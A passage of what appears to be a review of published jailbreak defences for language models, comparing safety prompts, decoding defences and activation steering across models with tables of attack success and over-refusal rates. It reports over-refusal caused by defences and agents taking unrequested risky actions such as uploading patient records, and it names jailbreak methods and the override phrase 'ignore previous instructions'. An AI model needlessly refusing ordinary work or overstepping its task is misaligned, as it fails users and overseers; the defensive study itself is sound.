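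Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models could already recognise harm and that safety prompts made them more likely to refuse in general. They found this in the activations of text models, and Long and colleagues later described the same safety shift in LLaVA-1.5. Their conclusion rests partly on a judgement by eye, however, and being able to separate two sets of 100 questions with a line doesn't prove that the difference affects whether the model answers.

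Their behavioural results are easier to interpret. They sampled 20 answers to each question and measured how often models complied with harmful questions and refused harmless ones. The table shows these percentages with no prompt and with Meta's prompt.

| Model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 21 |
| Code Llama | 4 → 1 | 6 → 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 → 5 | 1 → 8 |
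| Orca 2 | 54 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 65 → 20 | 0 → 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 27 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 → 12 | 0 → 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (December version) | 58 → 3 | 0 → 1 |

Safety prompts made the permissive models much safer and added few needless refusals. They made Llama 2 and Code Llama, the two models with extensive safety training, almost no safer and added the most needless refusals. These refusals would probably be more common on a test like XSTest, because Zheng and colleagues had removed any harmless questions that GPT-3.5 refused, which left easy ones. The prompt's wording also mattered, as Mistral v0.1 answered 55% of the harmful questions with the shortened prompt, compared with 20% with the full one.

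If an ordinary safety prompt pushes every request towards refusal, a better one would push harmless requests the other way. Zheng and colleagues built such a prompt by replacing its words with adjustable numbers, the embeddings that a model normally looks up for each token, and training only those. They first fitted a refusal score f to the activations, so that a higher f means a more likely refusal. For each request they then calculated

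Δ = f(x_θ) − f(x_0)

where x_0 is the activation with the original written prompt and x_θ the activation with the trained one. The main part of the training loss is −log σ(Δ) for a harmful request and −log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless one, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training therefore raises the refusal score of harmful requests and lowers that of harmless ones.

Averaged over the eight models, the trained version of Meta's prompt cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. For Llama 2, those refusals fell from 19% to 5%. When Zheng and colleagues removed the refusal part of the loss and trained the prompt only to keep harmful and harmless requests distinguishable, the rate of harmful answers was still 10.0%. This supports their view that the models' weakness was more in refusing harmful requests than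 in recognising them. The method needs access to the model's weights, so customers who can only send text to a commercial model cannot use it.

### Most room, or least to call on

In Zheng and colleagues' results, safety instructions help weakly aligned models most, because those models give harmful answers most often without them. But Xie and colleagues' account of Vicuna implies that such models benefit least, since they have little refusing behaviour for an instruction to trigger.

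The best support for the second reading comes from *SafeAligner* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the self-reminder with the paper's own decoding defence. GPT-4 scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe), and the scores were averaged over five kinds of jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B the self-reminder raised the average from 4.37 to 5.00, the highest score of any defence tested, including the paper's own. On Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, it raised the average from 3.15 to 4.08, half of the distance to a perfect score. Qwen1.5-7B had the most room to improve, but its average rose only from 1.83 to 2.14, a tenth of the distance.

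The form of the request explains much of the conflict between these results. Zheng and colleagues mostly used plain questions, whose harm even a permissive model could recognise. When they tried GCG attacks, the safety prompt still helped permissive models, cutting Orca 2's harmful answers from 82% to 8%. But they had taken the GCG text from attacks on Llama 2, and it did little to increase harmful answers from the most permissive models. OpenChat 3.5 gave harmful answers to 81% of the plain requests and 79% of those with the GCG text added.

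Huang and colleagues used jailbreaks that disguise the request much more thoroughly. On Qwen1.5, the reminder helped against the simplest of these, misleading openings, raising the score from 3.76 to 4.47. The score stayed at 1.00 for requests translated into other languages, and the reminder made almost no difference against requests in cipher or AutoDAN prompts.

Even in these cases, Qwen1.5 may have had some ability to recognise harm. When it checked its own finished answers, the score rose from 1.00 to 4.20 for translated requests and from 1.20 to 3.78 for AutoDAN. Harm may be easier to recognise in a written answer than in a disguised request. Alternatively, the check may have blocked answers indiscriminately, since Huang and colleagues rate this defence as damaging to general ability.

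Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement. Suppose an instruction raises a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by one standard deviation. An attack that succeeded 50% of the time would then succeed 16% of the time, a drop of 34 points. An attack that started at 99% would fall only to 91%, and one that started at 10% would fall to 1%. The same effect looks large on a moderately weak model and small on a very weak or very strong one. Studies that test only two or three models can therefore find that the instruction helps weaker models more, or that it helps stronger models more.

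The same safety prompt can have very different effects on models with similar starting rates. Mistral v0.1 complied with 86% of plain AdvBench requests and OpenChat 3.5 with 81%. Meta's prompt lowered Mistral's rate to 62% and OpenChat's to 10%. The starting rates are too close to explain that gap, so the two models must have differed in how they responded to the instruction, perhaps because OpenChat followed system prompts better.

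### Newer chat models

Most chat models now answer plain harmful requests safely so often that added defences have little room to improve them. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that, without added defences, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 99.0% of AdvBench requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 94.8%, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat to 54.8%. The rate can also depend on a model's settings. Pangu-Embedded-7B gave safe answers 99.8% of the time in its normal mode but 75.0% with its reasoning mode switched on.

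Safety prompts have more room to help when harmful requests are disguised. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a system prompt on a Qwen3.5 model, using harmful requests rewritten with persuasion techniques and in other languages. The prompt cut compliance from 59% to 46% for requests that used a logical appeal, and from 49% to 42% for those that misrepresented the user. Across all the rewrites, the prompted model still complied 19% of the time, whereas a version with further safety fine-tuning complied with almost none. The prompt closed less than half of the gap between the original model and the fine-tuned one.

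Few tests of recent models measure needless refusals alongside harmful answers. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measures both, for requests whose harm appears only when the model combines pieces of information. The researchers used a system prompt to ask the model to consider what harm the combined information could do. This substantially improved safety on all three models tested. On 100 harmless but sensitive queries, each asked at three context lengths, full refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2.

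The model that had refused the fewest harmless queries thus ended up refusing more of them. With about 300 answers per condition, the difference between the 7-point and 11-point rises could be chance. But both rises are too large to dismiss, and they show that a safety instruction can still cause over-refusal in a recent model that rarely refuses harmless queries without one. Shen and colleagues' reminder had a similar effect on Llama 3.1.

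### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by sending emails or looking up orders. It can take unsafe actions that nobody requested, so counting how often it refuses harmful requests misses much of what can go wrong.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety instructions on six models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents. The test has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service and finance. In 182 of them, the tools cause problems, for example by returning errors, incomplete data or text with hidden instructions. A model passes a scenario only if its final response is right and its tool calls match a reference sequence, so the score measures correct tool use much more than refusal.

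| Model | Change from safety instructions |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 |

The instructions had essentially no effect on the first three models, whose results changed by about two scenarios each. These models still had room to improve, since they failed more than a quarter of the scenarios on average. But about half of their failures came from leaving out a tool call that the task required, which a safety warning would do little to fix. DeepSeek more often chose the wrong tool, and Naik and colleagues suggest that it gained because the instructions included guidance on using tools. If so, its improvement is weak evidence about built-in safety, even though it seems to fit the idea that weaker models gain most.

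They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each proposed tool call before the agent could carry it out. It looked for missing arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant calls, and sent feedback so that the agent could try again. These checks added between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek). With Claude Opus 4.5, they fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios and caused 2 of 429 successful ones to fail. The comparison somewhat favours the checks, since they target the errors that the benchmark counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results.

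In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to safety in the usual sense. They gave agents ordinary tasks, with no harmful request or attacker, and recorded how often the agents chose a risky action, such as uploading patient records to an outside service to save time. GPT-4.1 chose a risky action in 20% of 400 scenarios, and in 17% when a system prompt told it to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour.

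That small net change combines larger changes in both directions. The prompt removed risky actions from about 8% of the scenarios (roughly 32) and introduced them in another 5% (roughly 20). Chen and colleagues suspect that the instruction shifted the agent's decisions in unintended ways, but random variation could also explain the changes. They ran the agent with some randomness in its word choices, so two runs without the prompt would also have disagreed on some scenarios, and they do not report how many. If the prompt had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would still occur about one time in eight.

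Telling the agent that it was risk-averse, with no mention of law or ethics, also brought the rate to 17%. A separate filter, Meta's Llama Guard 4, did no better than the instructions. It flagged about six of the 400 undefended runs, and only one of those was among the 80 the judge had marked as risky.

GPT-4.1 took risky actions in a fifth of the scenarios, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the instruction changed that rate very little. The model seemed able to recognise that the actions were wrong, since it approved of only 3.25% of them when Chen and colleagues described them and asked whether they were ethical. Judging an action that someone has pointed out may be much easier than noticing the problem in the middle of a task, and a general reminder to behave ethically doesn't specify which actions are problems.

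## The same defences on Vicuna, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

Shen and colleagues tested a safety instruction, SafeDecoding, self-examination (the model checks its own answer for harm) and a new method of their own on Vicuna 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. SafeDecoding stopped nearly all of the GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN jailbreaks on Vicuna, but on Qwen3 some attacks succeeded more often with it than with no defence. The results differed this much even though SafeDecoding adds refusing behaviour from a second model, which ought to make it less dependent on built-in safety than a safety instruction is.

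### How SafeDecoding picks the first words

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, started from an observation about Vicuna. Under a GCG attack, the model's most likely first word was "Sure", but words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", were still among the likeliest alternatives. A defence would only have to move those words to the top. The method works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model 36 harmful requests and keeps only the answers that GPT-4 classifies as refusals. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on these answers produces the expert.
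2. When a user sends a request, the protected model and the expert both rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding keeps the tokens near the top of both rankings, going far enough down to find at least five.
3. Each of these tokens gets a new score from the formula given earlier, P(y) = p_b(y) + α · (p_e(y) − p_b(y)).
4. The token with the highest score comes next. After two tokens, the protected model continues alone, which saves time and limits needless refusals.

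The published setting is α = 3, which pushes the combined score well past the expert's own prediction. The combined system can therefore refuse even when the expert gives refusal a fairly low probability. Suppose only two first words are possible, one refusing and one complying, so the refusing word is chosen if its score is above 0.5. If the protected model gives it a probability of 10%, the expert needs to give it only a little over 23%, because 0.10 + 3 × (0.234 − 0.10) is just above 0.5. With α = 0.5, the expert would need to give it more than 90%.

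Combining the two models can also turn a refusal into compliance. If the protected model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.90 and the expert gives it 0.75, the combined score is 0.90 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, and the combination complies even though each model alone would have refused. This can only happen when the expert is less likely to refuse than the model it protects. That is unlikely with a weakly aligned model but more plausible with a strongly aligned one, which 36 extra examples may not improve.

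In the original tests, SafeDecoding cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 4% on Vicuna and from 18% to 4% on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so these rates include some harmless, off-topic answers. They also scored the models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions. SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. A competing defence, which put examples of refusals in the prompt, raised Vicuna's score to 6.81 but lowered Llama 2's to 3.96. The tests did not include harmless requests that look dangerous.

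### Intervening only when two models keep disagreeing

Shen and colleagues designed Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD) to use the expert less often. The expert has about a billion parameters and comes from the same family as the larger models, so one expert can serve several of them. They trained the expert with a method meant to let it refuse later in an answer as well as in the first few words.

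Before answering, the protected model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity (S), for how directly usable the requested details are, for signs of evading safety rules, and for how specifically it targets real people or places. If P₁ and P₂ are the two highest of the last three ratings, the overall risk is

r = max(S, S/2 + (P₁ + P₂)/4)

A request with a severity of 4 and two other ratings of 8 gets 2 + 4 = 6. α is 0.9 for the whole answer if r is above 5, and 0.1 otherwise.

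While the model answers, NGSD measures how far the two models' predictions differ at each token:

I = ½ Σ |p_b(y) − p_e(y)|

This is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. NGSD adds I to a running total v that decays over time, v ← (1 − 1/τ) · v + I. When v reaches a threshold, NGSD uses the SafeDecoding formula to choose the next token and resets v. The design copies a simple model of a nerve cell, which builds up charge and then fires, hence the "single neuron" in the paper's title.

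In an invented example with τ = 2 and a threshold of 1, a steady disagreement of 0.6 raises the total to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so NGSD intervenes at the third token. A steady disagreement of 0.4 never triggers it, because the total levels off at 0.8. A single token with complete disagreement triggers it immediately.

Since α never exceeds 1, NGSD cannot overshoot the expert as SafeDecoding can. But it relies on the protected model to rate the request. When α is 0.1 in the two-word example, the refusing word becomes the more likely one only if the protected model already gives it more than 44%, even if the expert gives it 100%. NGSD therefore does little for a model that fails to recognise a harmful request. On Vicuna, though, the rating step made only a small difference against PAIR, which succeeded 8% of the time with the step removed and α fixed at 0.75, compared with 6% for the full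 method. The step probably does more to keep the model useful on harmless requests, because Shen and colleagues found no fixed α that gave both good safety and good usefulness.

### Attack success on the three models

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Prefill" means that the attacker supplied the first ten tokens of the answer.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Self-examination | SafeDecoding | NGSD |
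|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 96 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 76 | 36 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN | 86 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicuna | Prefill | 66.7 | 15.8 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | GCG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | PAIR | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | AutoDAN | 8 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Prefill | 50.0 | 4.2 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 | GCG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
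| Qwen3 | PAIR | 26 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen3 | AutoDAN | 6 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | Prefill | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 0.9 |

Under PAIR, SafeDecoding is the best of the three older defences on Vicuna and the worst on Qwen3, but on Qwen3 it did worse than the self-reminder by only one prompt (eight successful attacks against seven). These counts assume 50 prompts per attack, because Shen and colleagues do not give the number but their rates for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN move in steps of 2%. SafeDecoding's answers on Qwen3 were less harmful on average than the self-reminder's, scoring 1.92 against 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5.

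There is stronger evidence that SafeDecoding and self-examination swap ranks between Vicuna and Qwen3. Of about 150 GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN prompts, SafeDecoding let through 2 on Vicuna and self-examination let through 15. On Qwen3, SafeDecoding let through 16 and self-examination 4. Undefended Qwen3 also let through 16, so SafeDecoding's gains against PAIR were offset by equal losses against GCG and AutoDAN combined.

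The prefilling results are the clearest evidence that SafeDecoding can do harm. Prefilling success rates move in steps of 0.3%, which implies about 330 prompts, so successful attacks on Qwen3 rose from about 9 to 39. A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase under AutoDAN, from three successes to seven, could easily be.

On Vicuna, SafeDecoding barely affected prefilling. This is expected because its expert learned refusals that begin with the first word, and a prefilled answer has already started. Self-reminders did much better, cutting the rate from 66.7% to 15.8% on Vicuna and from 50.0% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1. Which defence looks best can therefore depend on the attack, even on a single model, as well as on the model.

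### Why a safety expert might make Qwen3 less safe

Shen and colleagues also ran SafeDecoding with two other experts, NGSD's small expert and a full-size copy of the protected model fine-tuned on NGSD's kind of safety data. On Qwen3, the small expert changed almost nothing, and PAIR, AutoDAN and ten-token prefilling succeeded exactly as often as with no defence. The full-size copy, like the original expert, made the model less safe, raising AutoDAN's success rate from 6% to 16% and prefilling's from 2.7% to 9.1%.

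Both experts that made Qwen3 less safe were fine-tuned copies of Qwen3. Light fine-tuning may have slightly weakened the copies' refusals, and a large α may have multiplied the difference, as in the example where two refusing models combine into a complying one. Measuring how often the experts refuse on their own would show whether this is correct.

The swaps also make it harder to judge SafeDecoding in general. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 92% of the time against SafeDecoding with NGSD's small expert, but 0% of the time with the original expert. Against NGSD, which used the same small expert, GCG succeeded 4% of the time. This supports Shen and colleagues' view that the gain came from their algorithm rather than from a better expert.

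They blame SafeDecoding's side effects partly on correcting every token, but the published version corrects only the first two. If they did correct every token, they tested a harsher defence than the original. Their Vicuna results for PAIR and AutoDAN are also identical to those of Xu and colleagues, down to the second decimal of the harmfulness score, even though the judges were different models, so they may have reused the earlier figures. Either way, in both papers SafeDecoding protects Vicuna well against these attacks.

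### Needless refusals and damaged answers

The first three columns of figures in the next table give the XSTest error rate, where lower is better. The last three give the percentage of harmless FalseReject requests that got a useful answer, where higher is better.

| Defence | XSTest errors, Vicuna | XSTest errors, Llama 3.1 | XSTest errors, Qwen3 | Useful answers, Vicuna | Useful answers, Llama 3.1 | Useful answers, Qwen3 |
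|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 79.2 | 22.0 | 60.0 |
| Self-reminder | 18.7 | 32.4 | 11.9 | 63.9 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| Self-examination | 18.7 | 18.4 | 15.1 | 70.7 | 15.7 | 51.1 |
| SafeDecoding | 25.0 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 49.9 | 29.7 | 49.9 |
| NGSD | 18.2 | 21.8 | 15.8 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 45.1 |

SafeDecoding protected Vicuna but reduced useful answers on FalseReject from 79.2% to 49.9%. MT-Bench had not shown this drop because its questions rarely look dangerous. Self-examination blocked the three jailbreaks nearly as often and kept useful answers at 70.7%, so it would be the better choice on Vicuna for most purposes.

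The XSTest error rate counts both refusing a safe question (fully or partly) and fully answering an unsafe one, so it does not measure over-refusal alone. But there is little doubt that over-refusal explains why Llama 3.1's error rate more than doubled with the self-reminder, adding about 76 errors on the 450 questions. It would be strange if the reminder made the model answer more unsafe questions. If it did not, it made the model refuse at least another 30% of the 250 safe ones.

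On Qwen3, the same reminder slightly reduced the XSTest error rate, from 13.6% to 11.9%. On FalseReject, however, every defence reduced Qwen3's useful answers, by 9 to 15 points. NGSD reduced them the most, and the reminder reduced them almost as much as it did on Vicuna. These findings do not support the conclusion Shen and colleagues draw from results like the XSTest one, that a strongly aligned model's own training dominates its refusals and the differences between defences become marginal. XSTest questions are short and relatively easy, so a recent model may handle them well and still become too cautious on FalseReject's longer ones.

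SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 was the only defence that increased useful answers on FalseReject, from 22.0% to 29.7%. The paper marks this figure with an asterisk that it never explains. The increase could be real, since an expert less cautious than Llama 3.1 would make the model refuse less often through the same formula. But without an explanation of the asterisk, the result is weak evidence.

The defences also affected tasks unrelated to safety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the self-reminder lowered accuracy from 21.5% to 11.4% on Vicuna and from 81.5% to 69.1% on Llama 3.1, but only from 93.2% to 92.8% on Qwen3. SafeDecoding lowered accuracy by about 11 to 13 points on all three models. NGSD lowered it by about 3 to 4 points on Vicuna and Llama 3.1 and had no effect on Qwen3. An instruction to be responsible should not make arithmetic harder, so the self-reminder probably distracts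 weaker models or makes them refuse ordinary questions, while Qwen3 is probably less affected by the extra text. That would be a difference in general ability, which would not show up in a comparison of safety training alone.

The paper's scores for general answer quality are less reliable. In the detailed results for Llama 3.1, the self-reminder and self-examination have the same scores on all five qualities tested, which looks like a copying error.

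### Refusals that do not stop

Some defences also produced badly formed refusals. In one example, under an earlier decoding defence, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, Vicuna began to comply with a harmful request, broke off mid-sentence to refuse, and then repeated the same refusal dozens of times. Shen and colleagues call this over-alignment. They saw it with defences that add text to the prompt as well as with those that change token probabilities.

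They attribute this to the defence concentrating probability on a few common refusing phrases, which also makes the model less likely to produce the special token that ends an answer. After refusing, the model is more likely to refuse again than to stop, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. Over-alignment differs from over-refusal because it can spoil a refusal that the model was right to make.

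NGSD handles this with a set of rules added at the end. Once the recent text contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the model can write at most 128 more tokens. Emoji and unusual characters also trigger the limit. Shen and colleagues say the rules never activate on harmless requests and do not affect the results. That is hard to accept as a general claim, since harmless answers can contain both apologies and emoji. A letter of condolence, for example, could trigger the limit and be cut off.

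### Does strength of alignment explain the results?

Shen and colleagues explain the pattern by how strongly each model is aligned. On weakly aligned models, defences that rely on the model's own safety awareness fall short, and an outside expert helps. On strongly aligned models such as Qwen3, a ceiling effect means that any defence can add little.

Llama 3.1, classed as weakly aligned, does not fit on a single scale from weak to strong alignment. Without added defences, it gave far fewer useful answers to FalseReject's harmless requests than Qwen3 did. It was harder than Qwen3 to attack with PAIR, and much weaker only against prefilling. A model that readily refuses at the first word but rarely changes course after that would show this combination.

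Defences that rely on the model's own judgement also succeed in cases where they would be expected to fail. Self-examination reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna from 86% to 4% and GCG's from 96% to 12%. The paper's appendix adds results for Llama 2 7B, which Shen and colleagues call weakly or moderately aligned. On that model, the simple self-reminder lowered PAIR's success rate from 26% to 2%, matching NGSD, and ten-token prefilling's from 26% to 0%, beating NGSD. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder did best on Llama 2 and cite its poor results on Vicuna as evidence that its effect depends on the model. This is a fair reading, but it puts Llama 2 among the models with enough built-in safety for such defences to draw on.

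A ceiling effect cannot explain why SafeDecoding made prefilling succeed more often on Qwen3, because a ceiling limits gains and does not cause losses.

### Seven more defences on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2

A later comparison shows similar reversals with mostly different defences. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven published defences and one of their own against seven kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They measured over-refusal with the safe questions from XSTest and 300 harmless questions from OKTest, a similar set. Each cell gives the average percentage of attacks blocked, then the average percentage of harmless questions refused.

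| Defence | How it works | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38 / 6 | 41 / 5 | 30 / 14 |
| ROSE | Steers away from predictions made under a harmful prompt | 80 / 10 | 45 / 3 | 51 / 18 |
| Self-CD | Contrasts predictions with and without a safety emphasis | 55 / 6 | 38 / 4 | 32 / 15 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Shifts a few activations towards safety | 77 / 9 | 70 / 7 | 42 / 17 |
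| Surgical | Removes a direction linked to false refusals | 76 / 18 | 40 / 5 | 79 / 9 |
| InferAligner | Adds safety vectors taken from an aligned model | 72 / 20 | 66 / 7 | 71 / 26 |
| CAST | Steers activations when the input meets a condition | 63 / 5 | 42 / 4 | 34 / 18 |
| AdaSteer | Adjusts the strength of steering for each input | 92 / 2 | 92 / 9 | 86 / 7 |
| TERM | Scales one layer's updates during the answer | 97 / 1 | 98 / 1 | 89 / 7 |

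The three undefended models blocked similar shares of the attacks, between 30% and 41%, but the same defence had very different effects on them. ROSE added 42 points on Llama 3.1, 21 on Gemma-2 and 4 on Qwen2.5. Surgical came second of the seven published defences on Gemma-2 but did slightly worse than no defence on Qwen2.5. It is meant to reduce needless refusals, and it cut them from 14% to 9% on Gemma-2 but tripled them on Llama 3.1.

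On all three models, AdaSteer blocked the most attacks of the seven defences and Self-CD blocked the fewest. Large differences between defences can persist across models, but the order in the middle of the ranking is much less stable.

A defence with a low refusal rate can still make ordinary answers worse. ROSE and Self-CD, which change token probabilities as SafeDecoding does, would look fairly harmless on the over-refusal tests alone. But when a judge compared ordinary answers from each defended model with those from the undefended one, answers produced with ROSE won less than 3% of the time on every model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Self-CD did about as badly.

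TERM needs no expert and no refusal direction. While the model reads the prompt, TERM records how widely one layer spreads its attention, the weighting that decides how much each earlier token matters. During the answer, it checks whether attention has become more spread out than before and keeps a running score C, between 0 and 1, of how long this has lasted. It then multiplies that layer's change to the latest activations by

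ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

On Llama 3.1, β is 9. The layer works normally when C is 0, contributes nothing when C is 1/9, and has its contribution fully reversed when C is 2/9 or higher. Dang and colleagues say the score does not measure harm, since harmless answers can also raise it. The defended model refused 78% of the harmless questions without the comparison to the prompt, and 83% without the running score.

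TERM has the best average in every column, but these results may overstate how well it works. In the published tests of alternative settings on Llama 3.1, the chosen settings always have the lowest refusal rate on XSTest or tie for it. XSTest also makes up half of the over-refusal measure in the main comparison, so the settings may be partly fitted to XSTest.

The figures for undefended Llama 3.1 also differ sharply from those of Shen and colleagues. In their tests, GCG never succeeded against it and AutoDAN succeeded 8% of the time, but Dang and colleagues report that the model failed to block 40% of GCG attacks and 70% of AutoDAN attacks. The two papers used different attack prompts and judges, and may also have used different input formats. When Dang and colleagues analysed Llama 3.1's activations, they left out the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends.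 If they ran the attacks in the same way, the model may have continued the text instead of answering as a safety-trained assistant. Whatever the reason, the same model can look much more strongly aligned in one paper than in another.

### How much room Qwen3 had

Dang and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen3, which lets us check the ceiling on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the average percentage of attacks blocked, then of harmless questions refused.

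| Model | No defence | With TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53 / 22 | 73 / 23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45 / 13 | 87 / 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56 / 6 | 78 / 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 / 5 | 68 / 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73 / 3 | 79 / 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 / 2 | 85 / 3 |

Undefended Qwen3-8B blocked 98% of GCG attacks and 95% of AutoDAN attacks, in line with the low attack success rates that Shen and colleagues found. But it blocked only 42% of harmful requests in other languages and 10% of those from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. A third of all attacks still succeeded, yet adding TERM improved that rate by less than two points. A small improvement on a strongly aligned model alone doesn't show that there were no attacks left to block.

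The larger models mostly blocked more attacks and refused fewer harmless questions, so they separated the two kinds of request better. The estimated d′, a measure of this separation, rose from about 0.9 for the smallest model to 2.9 for the largest, although the attacks and the harmless questions differ in much more than harm. TERM's gains did not change smoothly with model size and were largest at 1.7B and smallest at 8B.

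On Qwen3-14B, Dang and colleagues compared the outcome of each prompt with and without TERM. Of the 650 attack prompts, about 103 (15.9%) succeeded without the defence but failed with it, while about 56 (8.6%) succeeded only with it. Among 550 harmless questions, TERM removed 9 refusals and added 33.

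## Defences that use the model's own judgement of harm

Self-examination, in which a model checks its own answer for harm, stopped most jailbreaks on both Vicuna and Qwen3, two models with very different built-in safety. A variant has the model check the request instead of the answer. A developer can also look for signs of harm in the model's activations, which avoids a second round of text generation. Asking the model and reading its activations both require a model that can recognise harm, so one would expect them to fail on weakly aligned models.

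*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) tested both on nine chat models, three sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The attacks were requests for malware, prompt injections (text such as "ignore previous instructions"), PAIR and AutoDAN. The paper measured over-refusal with four sets of ordinary questions, including PIQA (physical common sense) and SIQA (social situations).

### Asking the model

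On Qwen2.5-0.5B, self-examination cut the success rate of malware requests from 91% to 42%. It also refused 72% of the PIQA questions, none of which the undefended model had refused. A weakly aligned model that can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones would produce this result, but self-examination also refused 51% of PIQA questions on Llama-3.1-8B, where only 9% of malware requests had succeeded. On Gemma-3-12B, it refused 2% of PIQA questions and 58% of SIQA questions.

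The next table shows averages across the four attacks and across the four sets of harmless questions. Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, then with self-examination of the answer.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 → 14 | 2 → 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 → 14 | 5 → 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 → 11 | 2 → 47 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30 → 1 | 0 → 12 |
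| Gemma-3-4B | 34 → 4 | 0 → 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29 → 15 | 0 → 22 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60 → 21 | 0 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 → 19 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 → 36 | 0 → 0 |

Neither a model's size nor its attack success rate without defences predicts how well self-examination works. Self-examination worked best on Gemma-3-4B, a mid-sized model that was easier to attack than any of the Llama models. On Llama-3.1-8B it removed a third of the successful attacks but refused nearly half of the harmless questions, so flagging answers at random would have worked about as well. Qwen2.5-7B flagged hardly any answers.

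Each model seems to have its own bias towards yes or no when asked whether something is harmful, and that bias has little to do with how often the model refuses requests. The wording of the check may add to the problem. Goren and colleagues noticed that AutoDefense, in which several copies of a model check an answer together, often called an answer harmful when it had too little context to judge. They added an instruction against this, but describe no such change for self-examination. Short answers to quiz questions give a checker very little context.

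### The refusal direction

The usual way to read a model's activations starts with a difference between two averages. For one layer of the model and one token position, x(t) is the activation (a long list of numbers) that prompt t produces. Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts separately gives

μ = average of x(t) over harmful prompts

ν = average of x(t) over harmless prompts

r = μ − ν

Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate r. Goren and colleagues choose among them with a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. Adding the right candidate to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should stop the model refusing harmful ones, and neither change should affect much else. The best candidate, r*, is the refusal direction. A new activation h then gets a score, its projection onto that direction:

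proj(h) = (h · r*) / ‖r*‖

The numerator multiplies h and r* entry by entry and adds the products, and ‖r*‖ is the length of r*. In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, harmful prompts average (4, 3) and harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference between them is r* = (3, 4), which has length 5. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average scores −0.2. A request with activation (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, slightly closer to the harmless average's score.

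AlignTree calculates this score at the last token of the prompt in every layer. It also uses the outputs of support vector machines, classifiers that can draw a curved boundary between two groups of activations. Goren and colleagues trained one for every layer at each of eight token positions and kept the most accurate. A random forest, in which 50 small decision trees vote, combines these signals and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

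### Does weak alignment make the refusal direction useless?

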